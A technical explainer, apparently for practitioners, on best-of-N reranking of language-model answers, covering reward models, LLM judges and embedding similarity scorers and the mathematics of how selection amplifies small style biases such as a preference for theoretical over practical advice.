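# Reranking sampled language model answers with a scorer, and the style biases this introduces

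## What reranking does and what counts as a style bias

Reranking is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The system samples several answers to one prompt, a second component scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Language models choose their words partly at random, so answers to the same prompt can differ in both correctness and style. One may be long, another may be preachy, and another may give instructions. Users get better answers if the scores track how well each answer serves them. But when a feature of the writing raises the score without helping the user, that feature becomes more common in the answers users see.

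### From N candidates to one answer

The N answers a model produces for a prompt are the candidates, together they form the pool, and the component that rates them is the scorer. The simplest form of reranking is best-of-N. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) describes it as drawing candidates y₁, …, y_N independently from the model on prompt x, computing a score r(x, yᵢ) for each, and returning the candidate with the highest score. A larger N raises the expected top score, with diminishing returns, and each extra candidate requires more computation.

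The highest-scoring answer may not be the best one, because the score is only a proxy for quality. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) calls the score a "learned proxy reward" and describes selecting answers by such a proxy as standard practice.

Suppose a user writes that a colleague keeps missing deadlines and asks how to handle it, and two candidate answers are both accurate and about equally long. The first explains theories of motivation, saying that people put in effort when they expect it to pay off, that they work worse when they have no say in the work, and that chronic lateness often has one of these causes. The second tells the user to ask for fifteen minutes in private, supplies an opening line ("The last two drafts came in late and I had to move the review. What's getting in the way?"), and suggests a date for a half-finished version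 and a point at which to bring in a manager. Only the second tells the user what to do. A reranker that reliably picks the first serves this user worse than choosing between the two at random.

### What does the scoring

A similarity scorer rates a candidate by how close it is to the question, a set of model answers, or the rest of the pool. Consensus selection compares each candidate with the rest of the pool and returns the one most similar to the others on average. Its main form is minimum Bayes risk decoding.

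Majority voting is the crudest method related to consensus selection. *Improve model accuracy with inference-time scaling*, by the software company Red Hat, documents a voting routine that by default compares the entire text of each response. This works for a question like the capital of France, but no two answers about the late colleague will match word for word, so no answer would get more than one vote. *Lightweight reranking for language model generations* (Jain, Ma and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by computing simple statistics between pairs of candidates, which requires no trained scorer.

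Trained scorers come in two kinds. A reward model is a model that developers train on preference comparisons to give an answer a single score. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then typically take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach one that produces a single number, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain. The usual link between the numbers and the annotators' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

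P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 0.2 gives 55%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices the annotators made.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes no probability. Jacobson and colleagues point out that raw scores are therefore not comparable across prompts. If an answer about deadlines scores 3.0 and an answer about tax scores 1.0, that does not mean the deadline answer is better. Finding out what a reward model favours requires comparing candidates for the same prompt.

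The formula also includes which answer won, but not why. Liu and colleagues work through a simple case in which the score is a weighted sum of the answer's features. Training then amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the winner's features and the loser's. Suppose annotators chose answers for their accuracy, and the accurate answers also happened to be longer. Training can then give length some of the weight that belongs to accuracy, particularly if the model's features capture accuracy poorly.

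Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. A candidate that leads by 0.2 is always selected, even though the formula gives it only slightly better than even odds of being preferred. This is part of how selection can turn a slight preference into a large one.

The other trained scorer is the LLM judge, a language model prompted to score answers or choose between them. Red Hat's sample code for best-of-N uses the same model to write four candidate answers and to judge them. Research often groups LLM judges with reward models. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) call reward models "discriminative judges" and prompted models "generative judges", and find substantial biases in both.

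### Where the method came from and where it runs

Reranking is older than chatbots. Statistical translation systems produced an N-best list, the N most promising translations of a sentence, and a further model rescored the list. *Reranking Machine Translation Hypotheses with Structured and Web-based Language Models* (Wang, Stolcke and Zheng, 2021) reports that doing this on the American translation evaluations of 2006 and 2007 gained up to 1.6 points of BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human translations. By the time of *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), translation researchers could use both kinds of scorer, either estimating the quality of each candidate or applying minimum Bayes risk decoding with a metric that compares texts. In 2020, Google's chatbot Meena sampled a set of replies and returned the one to which its own model assigned the highest probability.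 Best-of-N with a reward model instead ranks answers by a score learned from human preferences.

The leading laboratories now report results obtained this way. For its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, released in September 2025, Anthropic sampled several attempts at each coding problem, discarded those that broke the visible tests, and used "an internal scoring model" to select the best of the rest. The model scored 82.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, compared with 77.2% without the extra computation. The test filter accounts for some unknown part of that gain. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports that an earlier model scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with a learned scoring model and computation equivalent to 256 samples. Anthropic added that the method was not available in the newly deployed model.

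Both of those are benchmark runs, but the code editor Cursor also does this in a shipped product. Its version 2.2 evaluates all of a user's parallel agent runs once they finish, recommends one, and explains why it won. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 in a setting that uses parallel computation at answer time. This is weaker evidence of reranking, since parallel computation need not involve a scorer. In mathematics, *MaxProof* (Cheng, 2026) uses one model to write, check, repair and rank a population of proofs, and a tournament among them to pick the proof to return. The system scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

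OpenHands (2026), which makes coding agents, measured a scorer's contribution more cleanly by looking only at problems where at least one run had succeeded and at least one had failed. Picking at random among eight runs solved 57.9% of these problems, and picking with a trained critic solved 73.8%. People can check a scorer for code or proofs against right answers, but they have no such test for advice about a colleague who is often late, so a scorer can favour answers that lecture the user for months without failing a test.

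### Style shift and style bias

An attribute is any describable feature of an answer, such as its length, its jargon or its being theoretical. The style shift for an attribute is the difference in that attribute between the answers the reranker selects and answers drawn at random from the same pools:

style shift = average over prompts of ( attribute of the selected candidate − average of the attribute over its pool )

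Suppose 3 in 8 candidates (37.5%) are theoretical and the reranker returns a theoretical answer on 60% of prompts. The shift towards theoretical answers is then 22.5 percentage points.

The comparison has to use the same pools because some prompts call for theory, and some language models lecture whatever the prompt. The scorer causes neither of these, and the subtraction removes their effect. If all eight candidates lecture, the shift is zero however strongly the scorer favours lectures. The user still gets a lecture, but preventing that would mean changing the language model or its instructions.

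A style bias is the part of a scorer's preference for an attribute that the answers' quality for the user does not justify. Identifying a bias therefore requires a judgement about quality, which measuring a style shift does not. A reranker may shift towards practical answers because the practical candidates are better, and a biased scorer may produce no visible shift because the candidates in its pools hardly vary in the attribute.

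Some shifts are intentional. The translation reranker in *Mutual Information and Diverse Decoding Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2016) scores each translation with a weighted sum of several log-probabilities and an explicit length term, with the weights tuned to maximise BLEU. Liu and colleagues list politeness, tone and creativity among the properties that are hard to teach through a single correct answer and easier through comparisons, so a reward model that favours a polite answer over a rude one may be doing what its developers trained it to do.

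Whether a preference is right can also depend on the prompt. Red Hat uses the example of a prompt for an explanation of how a CPU works for someone with no technical background. A scorer that favours plain words helps there, but may select less precise answers when a chip designer asks. In the running example, a student writing an essay on why colleagues miss deadlines might well want the theories of motivation. Anyone claiming a style bias therefore has to specify the kind of prompt as well as the scorer and the attribute.

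### Bias and plain error

A scorer can also pick a worse answer because it cannot tell which answer is better. Zhou and colleagues formally distinguish this from bias. They use Q for the qualities of the answers that matter to the task, Z for attributes that do not, and C for the context of the judgement, such as the order of the answers. An ideal judgement depends only on Q, but a real one may also depend on Z and C. The scorer is biased when changes in Z or C systematically shift its judgement while Q stays fixed. It makes a judgement error when it misestimates Q because it lacks knowledge or reasoning ability.

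The paper's examples of error are deliberately simple. In the first, the question is the square root of 36. One answer gives 6 and explains that 6 times 6 is 36, while the other gives 7 and explains, equally fluently, that 7 times 7 is 36. A judge that prefers the second answer has failed at arithmetic. In the other example, someone too shy to start a conversation says "I just kept the ice there", and the judge accepts a misreading of the remark. Earlier benchmarks had classified such failures as biases, under the names "fallacy-oversight bias" and "familiar knowledge bias".

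In the example of the late colleague, the scorer makes an error if it picks a script that tells the user to shame the colleague in front of the team because it fails to predict that this will backfire. It shows a bias if it marks down sound scripts in favour of lectures that are no more useful to the user. The distinction matters for fixing the reranker. Errors unrelated to style lower quality without shifting the output towards any particular style, and a more capable scorer should make fewer of them. A bias shifts the output in the same direction across many prompts. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure bias using only comparisons that the judge got right before they added the irrelevant attribute. If the verdict then flips, an inability to judge the original comparison is unlikely to be the cause.

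In practice, a style bias can be hard to separate from a gap in knowledge. A scorer that cannot check a calculation may instead favor the answer that sounds more confident. The definition also assumes that someone has already decided which attributes are relevant. The order of two answers on a page is clearly irrelevant, but whether an answer's emphasis on theory or practice is relevant depends on what the user asked.

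None of the twelve bias types in Zhou and colleagues' taxonomy is a preference for theoretical answers. The closest is "concreteness", a preference for specific details, which they say includes both numerical values and complex terminology. In the running example, specific details are typical of the script and complex terminology is typical of the lecture. Concreteness therefore covers features of both, so "theoretical" needs its own definition.

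### Telling theoretical from practical

Two people who rate whole answers by feel will disagree, mostly about mixed ones. It is safer to rate sentence by sentence:

- A sentence is practical if it tells the user something to do, say or check in the situation described, specifically enough that a bystander could tell whether the user had done it.
- A sentence is theoretical if it states a general concept, cause or finding and gives the user nothing to do.
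- Sentences that do both count as practical. Sentences that do neither drop out.

| Sentence | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People put in more effort when they expect it to pay off. | Theoretical | General claim, no action |
| Ask for fifteen minutes in private before the next deadline. | Practical | A bystander could check it |
| People keep to dates they choose, so let him name the next one. | Practical | General claim with an action attached |
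| Log each slippage against the critical path. | Practical | Jargon does not change the rating |
| Try to be understanding. | Drops out | No bystander could tell |

An answer's theory share is the number of theoretical sentences divided by the total number of theoretical and practical sentences. A lecture with eight theoretical sentences and one practical one has a share of 0.89. Answers at two thirds or above count as theoretical, answers at one third or below as practical, and the rest, including any with no rated sentences, as mixed. These cut-offs are conventions, but it is important to fix them before anyone looks at which candidates won. Using a share keeps an answer's length out of the measure, and the rule on jargon keeps vocabulary out. Length and vocabulary are separate attributes, and a scorer may favour either one.

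The definition is good enough when two raters, working independently and without seeing the scores, agree on the labels for the same few dozen candidates. Raw agreement overstates their consistency because some labels match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For example, if the raters agree 85% of the time and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.7. If kappa is well below 0.7, the sentences the raters disagreed on usually show which rule is missing.

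## How selection amplifies a small preference

Style can change what users read even if it accounts for only a small part of a scorer's ratings. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer in the pool, and a small style bonus makes more difference near the top of the pool than in the middle. How much more depends on how the scores are distributed, which we can illustrate with two simple cases, one with normally distributed scores and one with two distinct styles.

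### When scores follow a normal distribution

Suppose that the scores of all the answers a language model might give to one prompt are jointly normal with some attribute of those answers, such as theory share. Each then follows a bell curve, and plotting one against the other gives an elliptical cloud. Let ρ be the within-prompt correlation, which is the correlation between score and attribute among answers to the same prompt. Answers that score z standard deviations above the mean are then, on average, ρz standard deviations above the mean on the attribute.

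The winner is the candidate with the largest z. Write m_N for the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and σ for the attribute's standard deviation. Then:

style shift = ρ × σ × m_N

| N | m_N | Shift at ρ = 0.3, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 |

If this scorer's ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with theory share, and theory share averages 0.40 among the candidates with a standard deviation of 0.25, best-of-16 selection raises the average to about 0.53. The scorer's preference would be easy to overlook because theory share would explain only 9% of the variance in its ratings (0.3 squared).

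Most of the style shift occurs at small N, because the expected maximum m_N grows roughly like √(2 log N). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this approximation to study how far a system can usefully optimise against a learned reward. Going from 16 candidates to 1,000 raises m_N only from 1.77 to 3.24, and cutting N from 16 to 4 still leaves more than half of the style shift.

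The correlation between style and score has to be measured among answers to the same prompt. Suppose philosophy questions attract both theoretical answers and high scores, but theoretical answers to any single question score no higher than the others. Pooling answers across all questions gives a positive correlation, but best-of-N only compares answers to the same question, so it doesn't make the selected answers more theoretical. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) makes this point about length.

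The same formula applies to quality. If the score has a correlation of 0.5 with quality and 0.3 with theory share, selection that raises quality by one standard deviation also raises theory share by 0.6 standard deviations. In this model, a larger pool increases both gains but doesn't change the ratio between them.

### Two styles and a small bonus

Attributes are often closer to yes or no than to a bell curve. Suppose that 40% of candidates are theoretical and the rest practical, and that the scorer adds 0.5 to the theoretical ones. Scores otherwise vary only by random noise, drawn independently from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a long right tail and a standard deviation of 1.28. Gumbel noise is a natural choice because the probability that one answer outscores another then follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. With a bonus of 0.5, a theoretical answer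 outscores a practical one 62% of the time.

The chance that one Gumbel draw stays below t is exp(−e^(−t)). The chance that k independent draws all stay below t is exp(−k·e^(−t)), which is the same curve moved up by log k. So in a pool with k theoretical candidates, the best theoretical score is a Gumbel draw moved up by 0.5 + log k, and the best practical score is one moved up by log(N − k). Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives:

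P(a theoretical candidate wins) = k·e^0.5 / (k·e^0.5 + N − k)

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) derives the general result for any number of options with different average scores. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, each theoretical candidate is about 1.65 times as likely to be selected as each practical candidate.

k varies from pool to pool, so the last step is to average over it. With N = 2, both candidates are practical in 36% of pools and both are theoretical in 16%. The other 48% contain one of each, and the theoretical candidate is selected in 62% of those. The theoretical share among selected answers is therefore 0.16 + 0.48 × 0.62, or 46%. The calculation is the same for larger pools. The last column below replaces the Gumbel noise with normal noise of the same standard deviation.

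| N | Theoretical share, Gumbel noise | Theoretical share, normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 46% | 45% |
| 4 | 49% | 50% |
| 8 | 51% | 54% |
| 16 | 52% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 70% |
| 1,000,000 | 52% | 82% |

Under Gumbel noise, the theoretical share of selected answers levels off at 52% as the pool grows. Small pools often contain only one style, so the bonus cannot change which style wins. In large pools, close to 40% of candidates are theoretical, and each is 1.65 times as likely to be selected as a candidate of the other style. A theoretical candidate therefore wins 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.60), or about 52%, of the time. Adding more candidates in the same proportions does not change this share.

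### Why the tails matter

The ceiling comes from the far right tail of the Gumbel curve, where each extra point makes a score e times rarer. A bonus of 0.5 therefore makes a theoretical candidate 1.65 times as likely as a practical one to reach a high score, however high that score is.

The tail of a normal distribution thins out faster the further it goes. In the normal column of the table, a theoretical candidate is 2.0 times as likely as a practical one to score about two standard deviations above the practical average, and 4.4 times as likely to score about four above it. Winning scores rise with the size of the pool, so this advantage keeps growing and the share of winners that are theoretical approaches 100%. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) prove that if correct and incorrect answers both have normal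 scores with equal spread, the group with the higher average eventually always wins. The proof also applies to theoretical and practical answers. The share rises slowly, though, and up to N = 16 the two columns differ by no more than about five points.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three cases for a score that equals a bounded quantity plus independent noise. With normal noise, the highest scores go to candidates with the most of that quantity. With noise whose tail falls exponentially, as the Gumbel's does, the effect reaches a plateau. With heavy-tailed noise, which occasionally produces enormous errors, the effect fades away in very large pools, because an extreme score then reflects almost nothing but extreme noise. Gui and colleagues have answer quality in mind, but the bounded quantity can also be a style bonus, and their plateau formula then gives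 the 52% above. Heavy-tailed noise would eventually remove a style shift, but only because it would make the scorer useless.

Real reward models probably do not have heavy-tailed error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for extreme scores in reward models and found tails consistent with light-tailed error. This does not establish whether there is a ceiling, because exponential and normal tails both count as light.

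Knowing only that a scorer prefers theoretical answers 62% of the time in pairs is not enough to predict what it will do with a thousand candidates. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) compares choices under Gumbel noise with choices under its mirror image, which has the long tail on the left. The choice probabilities are identical with two options but differ with more, sometimes by a factor of about two. In the two-style example, mirrored noise would give the same 46% share of theoretical answers at N = 2, but that share would climb towards 100% as N grows.

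A style can also win on spread alone. Suppose practical answers score 0.5 higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0, while scores for theoretical answers are more erratic, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Practical answers win most small contests, but the very highest scores increasingly belong to lectures. Yano and colleagues estimate the crossover for normal scores as:

n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

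This gives 23 here, which is presented as a rough scale. It is very rough, because with exact expected maxima the best lecture catches up with the best practical answer only at about 100 candidates of each style. Still, comparing average scores would suggest that this scorer favours practical answers, but it would return mostly lectures from a large enough pool.

All of these cases follow from one expression. Let U be the fraction of possible answers to the prompt that score below a given answer. Best-of-N multiplies that answer's chance of appearing by N·U^(N−1). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses this to express the shift in any yes-or-no attribute without assuming normality. At N = 8, an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes 16 times rarer and one at the top becomes 8 times more common. At N = 64, almost half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores. The effect on style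 therefore depends on how theoretical the top-ranked answers are, which an average over all answers can fail to show.

### The bound on total drift

Researchers often summarise best-of-N by how far it moves the system from the base model, meaning the language model without reranking. The usual measure is the KL divergence. For each answer the reranker might return, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer is with reranking than without it, and average over the returned answers. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that:

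KL divergence ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, the limit is 0.19 at N = 2, 0.64 at N = 4, 1.20 at N = 8 and 1.84 at N = 16. The formula is close to exact only when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice in a pool, although earlier work had treated it as exact.

A slowly growing limit on total drift is a poor safeguard against style shifts, because changing a single style takes very little drift. Raising the theoretical share from 40% to 52%, while changing nothing else about the answers, takes a divergence of only 0.03. Raising it to 100% takes 0.92, which is within the limit at N = 8. Beirami and colleagues give a more extreme example, with two equally likely outputs and a scorer that always prefers the same one. At N = 8 the preferred output appears 99.6% of the time, and the divergence never exceeds 0.69 however large N becomes.

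The limit is no stricter for attributes that vary continuously. Aouad and colleagues show that a divergence of K can raise an average reward by at most σ√(2K) when rewards are normal, and the same inequality holds for any normal attribute. At N = 16, this allows a shift of up to 1.92 standard deviations. A scorer that rated answers only on theory share would shift it by 1.77, so even this worst case falls within the limit.

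A system with a smaller divergence is not necessarily safer. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) constructs a case with three equally likely outputs, one of which the scorer overrates. A change with a divergence of 0.280 moves probability away from the overrated output, which narrows the gap between the average score and the outputs' true quality. A change with a divergence of only 0.013 widens that gap because it moves probability onto the overrated output.

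A more useful limit comes from the multiplier N·U^(N−1), which never exceeds N. Selection can therefore make a style at most N times as common as it was in the base model. At N = 8, a style found in 1% of candidates can make up at most 8% of the output. The limit doesn't restrict a style that 40% of candidates already have, because eight times 40% is more than 100%.

### What makes the shift larger or smaller

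The size of the shift depends on how varied the candidates are in style. In the two-style example, the Gumbel limit raises a 40% share to 52%, but it raises 5% to only 8% and 95% to 97%. A share of 0% or 100% doesn't change. The bonus has the largest effect when the two styles are about equally common, so anything that makes the candidates more varied in style, such as more random sampling, lets the scorer's preference change the results more.

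The shift also grows when the candidates are close in quality. The effect of the 0.5 bonus depends on how much scores vary for other reasons, and much of that variation should come from real differences in quality. If the other variation halves, the same bonus counts for twice as much, and the limit rises from 52% to 64%. On an easy prompt, such as the one about the late colleague, all eight candidates may give sound advice, and the scorer then chooses between them on style. As language models improve and their answers to ordinary questions become uniformly good, an unchanged scorer may well produce larger style shifts.

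When the candidates are all good and nearly equal in quality, the scorer's style preference does limited harm on any one prompt, but the harm adds up when thousands of users get the same kind of answer. Selection rules that sometimes return a candidate other than the highest-scoring one reduce the shift in style, though they also lower quality somewhat.

### How many candidates are too many

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested whether extra candidates can make the answers worse overall. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As N grew, the score from the small model kept rising, while the score from the large one rose and then fell. They fitted the large model's score with the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β depend on the size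 of the small model and its training data. They chose this curve using pools of up to 1,000 candidates and then confirmed it on pools of up to 60,000.

A style bias alone need not make quality fall as N grows. In the normal model, expected quality rises with N as long as quality and score are positively correlated. Gao and colleagues likewise observe that independent normal noise reduces the gain but never reverses it. Quality falls only if answers at the very top of the ranking are worse than those slightly below.

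Wahi computes an example with five possible answers. The scorer ranks three of them correctly but gives its two highest scores to poor answers, which the base model produces 3.5% and 0.5% of the time. Average quality is 0.31 without reranking and peaks at 0.68 with 8 candidates. With 100 candidates it falls to 0.29, slightly worse than without reranking, because a pool that large usually contains at least one of the overrated answers.

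*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025; ICML 2026) gives the most developed theory of the best number of candidates, N. It models each answer and the truth as numbers, and the scorer penalises an answer by its squared distance from the scorer's own target. If that target is close enough to the truth, more candidates always reduce the error. If it is far off, the error falls and then rises as N grows, so the best N is finite.

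Selecting from too many candidates can also overshoot the best style for the user. Suppose a user is best served by an answer that is 20% theory, candidates average 10%, and the scorer rates answers highest at 70%. Choosing the top-scoring answer from a few candidates adds some useful explanation, but choosing from hundreds pushes the share past 20% and gives the user too much theory.

In slides for the conference, Halder and Pehlevan give a more general condition. Reranking helps when higher scores go with lower error. Strict selection can start to hurt when candidates with scores far above or below average have larger errors. Stricter selection also narrows the range of scorers for which more candidates always help, and best-of-N is the strictest rule.

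Halder and Pehlevan describe their experimental results as qualitative support for their theory, which assumes that the candidates are independent. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered school mathematics problems. When a small general-purpose language model with a simple prompt judged the answers, the error was lowest at a finite number of candidates, N. With a specialised scorer that checks each step of the reasoning, the error fell almost steadily, by about 12% for each doubling of N.

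Gui and colleagues prove that the curve of quality against N has no more turns than the curve of quality against score rank. If quality rises and then falls with rank, a builder can stop at the first N where an extra candidate no longer helps. If quality changes direction more often with rank, the first peak may not be the highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that quality either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once as N grows, which is too strong as a general rule because quality might in principle rise and fall more than once.

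Gui and colleagues found few such declines across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, and all of them were in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems, accuracy showed no clear decline up to N = 256 when one reward model was given both the question and the answer. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had dropped by 6 percentage points at N = 256. Aouad and colleagues find that the divergence a scorer can usefully support grows with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons used to train it, so the best N is smaller for a scorer trained on few comparisons.

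These experiments measure correctness or the score of a stand-in reward model, not style. The pool size that maximises accuracy can still shift style a lot. With four candidates and a correlation of 0.3 between score and style, the shift is already 0.31 standard deviations.

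## Which styles similarity scorers favour

The style a scorer favours depends on how the scorer works. Reward models and LLM judges are built to assess quality, while a similarity scorer only measures how close a candidate is to another text, which its builder hopes goes with quality. Similarity scorers favour different styles depending on whether they compare candidates with the question, with stored answers or with each other.

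### Similarity to the question

Most similarity scorers use an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

score(y) = cos(E(x), E(y)) = E(x)·E(y) / (‖E(x)‖ ‖E(y)‖)

Here x is the question, y is the candidate and E is the embedding model. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. Search engines use this score to find documents, so a developer who already runs a search engine can apply it to candidates with little extra work. The main alternative is a cross-encoder, a model that takes the question and answer as one input and outputs a relevance score f(x, y). It is slower, but it can relate particular words in the answer to particular words in the question.

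If the model embeds questions and answers in the same way, a candidate that copied the question would get a perfect cosine score. Real candidates rarely do that, but many open by restating the question. "When a colleague keeps missing deadlines, the cause is often low motivation" shares five words with the question "A colleague keeps missing deadlines. How do I handle it?", while "Ask for fifteen minutes in private before Thursday" shares none. Theoretical sentences tend to be about the subject that the question names, while practical ones tend to be about the next step, which it doesn't name. A scorer of this kind may therefore favour theory, but this prediction still needs testing on generated answers.

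The evidence that shared words matter comes from document search. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied dense retrievers, which rank documents by embedding similarity. They built pairs of documents that differed in one respect and compared their scores over 250 factual questions. Documents scored higher when they used the same form of a name as the question ("US" rather than "United States" if the question said "US"), when they repeated the name, and when the relevant sentence came first. A relevant sentence also scored higher alone than when followed by the rest of its article. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute this preference for short texts to the retriever compressing the whole document into one vector, so that additional material dilutes the relevant part.

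A further test combined several of these features in pairs of documents. One document gave the name from the question twice, then a sentence that mentioned it without answering the question. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. For a question about who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the first document repeats the title and adds that the game received mixed reviews. Across eight retrieval models, the document with the answer scored higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs. The test is deliberately extreme, since a language model is unlikely to surround its answer with unrelated sentences, but it shows that a document can score far higher for mentioning a subject than for answering a question about it.

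The beginning of a text also affects similarity scores more than the end. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted irrelevant text into documents or deleted parts of them, then measured how similar the altered versions were to the originals. Changes at the start lowered the similarity by up to 12.3% more than changes at the end. So a candidate answer probably gains more from restating the question in its first line than further down.

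At least some of this depends on the training data. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight models on documents with the relevant passage at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Balancing the three positions reduced the models' sensitivity to position by 56–87%. Two embedding models can therefore have quite different biases, so findings about one may not apply to another.

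Scorers may also favour particular content. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) found that eight retrievers gave higher scores to passages mentioning the answer the model itself rated as likely, even when the passage stated the wrong relation. In reranking answers about lateness, the equivalent would be a scorer that favours candidates naming the usual explanation, whether or not they say anything useful about it.

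Cross-encoders and larger language models are better at this task, but shared words still go with their successes and failures. Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, compared six language model rerankers with BM25, a standard keyword score that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. For each question they computed:

D = highest BM25 score among the right passages − highest BM25 score among the wrong passages

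When D is negative, some wrong passage matches the question's words better than any right one. The table gives the percentage of questions for which BGE, one of the stronger rerankers, ranked a right passage first.

| Dataset | D below −0.5 | D of −0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search queries, Wikipedia passages) | 31% | 85% |
| LitQA2 (biomedical papers) | 47% | 92% |
| DRUID (fact-checking, web pages) | 24% | 85% |

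GPT-4o shows the same pattern on DRUID, with 32% and 83%. Some of the drop must have other causes, because Hagström and colleagues also found that correct passages with few shared words often lacked the context needed to recognise them as correct. GPT-4o's overall result on DRUID rose from 73% to 83% when the prompt asked whether the claim was accurate and named the person who made it, instead of giving only the claim.

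These findings all come from document retrieval and apply to generated answers only by analogy. A search engine has to separate a few relevant passages from many irrelevant ones. Sampled answers all come from one model answering one prompt, so nearly all of them are on topic and many are of similar length. They will differ less than passages in a search, both in how many of the question's words they share and in relevance, so it is unclear whether the bias would matter more or less than it does in search.

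### Similarity to stored model answers

Someone who has collected good answers to earlier questions can score each candidate by its closeness to them:

score(y) = max over m in M of cos(E(y), E(m))

M is the stored set, and some designs average over M instead of taking the maximum. Copying the question no longer earns a high score, but the comparison covers everything the embedding captures, including register, the kind of language used in a setting such as a journal or a help desk.

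Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, model the embedding of a text as a sum of parts: one for its content, one for known features such as its source, one for unknown features, and noise. The similarity of two texts then contains a term for matching content and another for matching source, along with cross terms. Leaving out the cross terms and everything unknown gives:

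similarity = content match + register match

If the stored answers come from an archive of academic papers, then for the question about the late colleague, the script might score 0.50 for content and 0.05 for register, and the lecture 0.45 and 0.20. The lecture would rank higher, with a total of 0.65 against 0.55, although its content matches less well. Adding more papers to the archive wouldn't help, because the lecture would have the same advantage in register with every paper.

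Fan and colleagues measured how much a text's source affects embedding similarity, using summaries of United States Supreme Court cases. Given a summary from one source, each of ten embedding models had to find the summary of the same case from another. The models ranked the right summary first 18% to 31% of the time when the sources were Wikipedia and the legal database LexisNexis, and 56% to 79% of the time when they were LexisNexis and Oyez, which both publish technical summaries of the court's opinion. Removing linearly encoded information about the source from the embeddings raised the range for Wikipedia and LexisNexis to 31–41%, so that information had been preventing some correct matches.

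However, Wikipedia and LexisNexis differ in the facts they include about a case as well as in style. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) comes closer to isolating style, and found in both French and English that variation in style, as well as in topic, affects how widely embeddings spread. Neither work tested the ranking of generated answers, but a scorer that compares answers with an archive of papers can reasonably be expected to favour theory, and one that compares them with help-desk replies to favour instructions.

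Bias towards the style of the stored set is the easiest similarity bias to control, since the builder chooses the set. A builder who wants scripts can store scripts, which makes the resulting shift intentional. But one set usually serves many kinds of prompt, so a student writing an essay on why people miss deadlines would get a script too, unless the system keeps separate sets and can tell which one to use.

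### Consensus selection

Consensus selection needs no question and no archive. Jain and colleagues write its score as an average of pairwise similarities:

score(yᵢ) = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ sim(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i

Minimum Bayes risk decoding treats the model's possible outputs as guesses at the ideal answer and returns the candidate with the highest expected similarity to them (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025, *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*). In practice the expectation is an average over the sampled answers.

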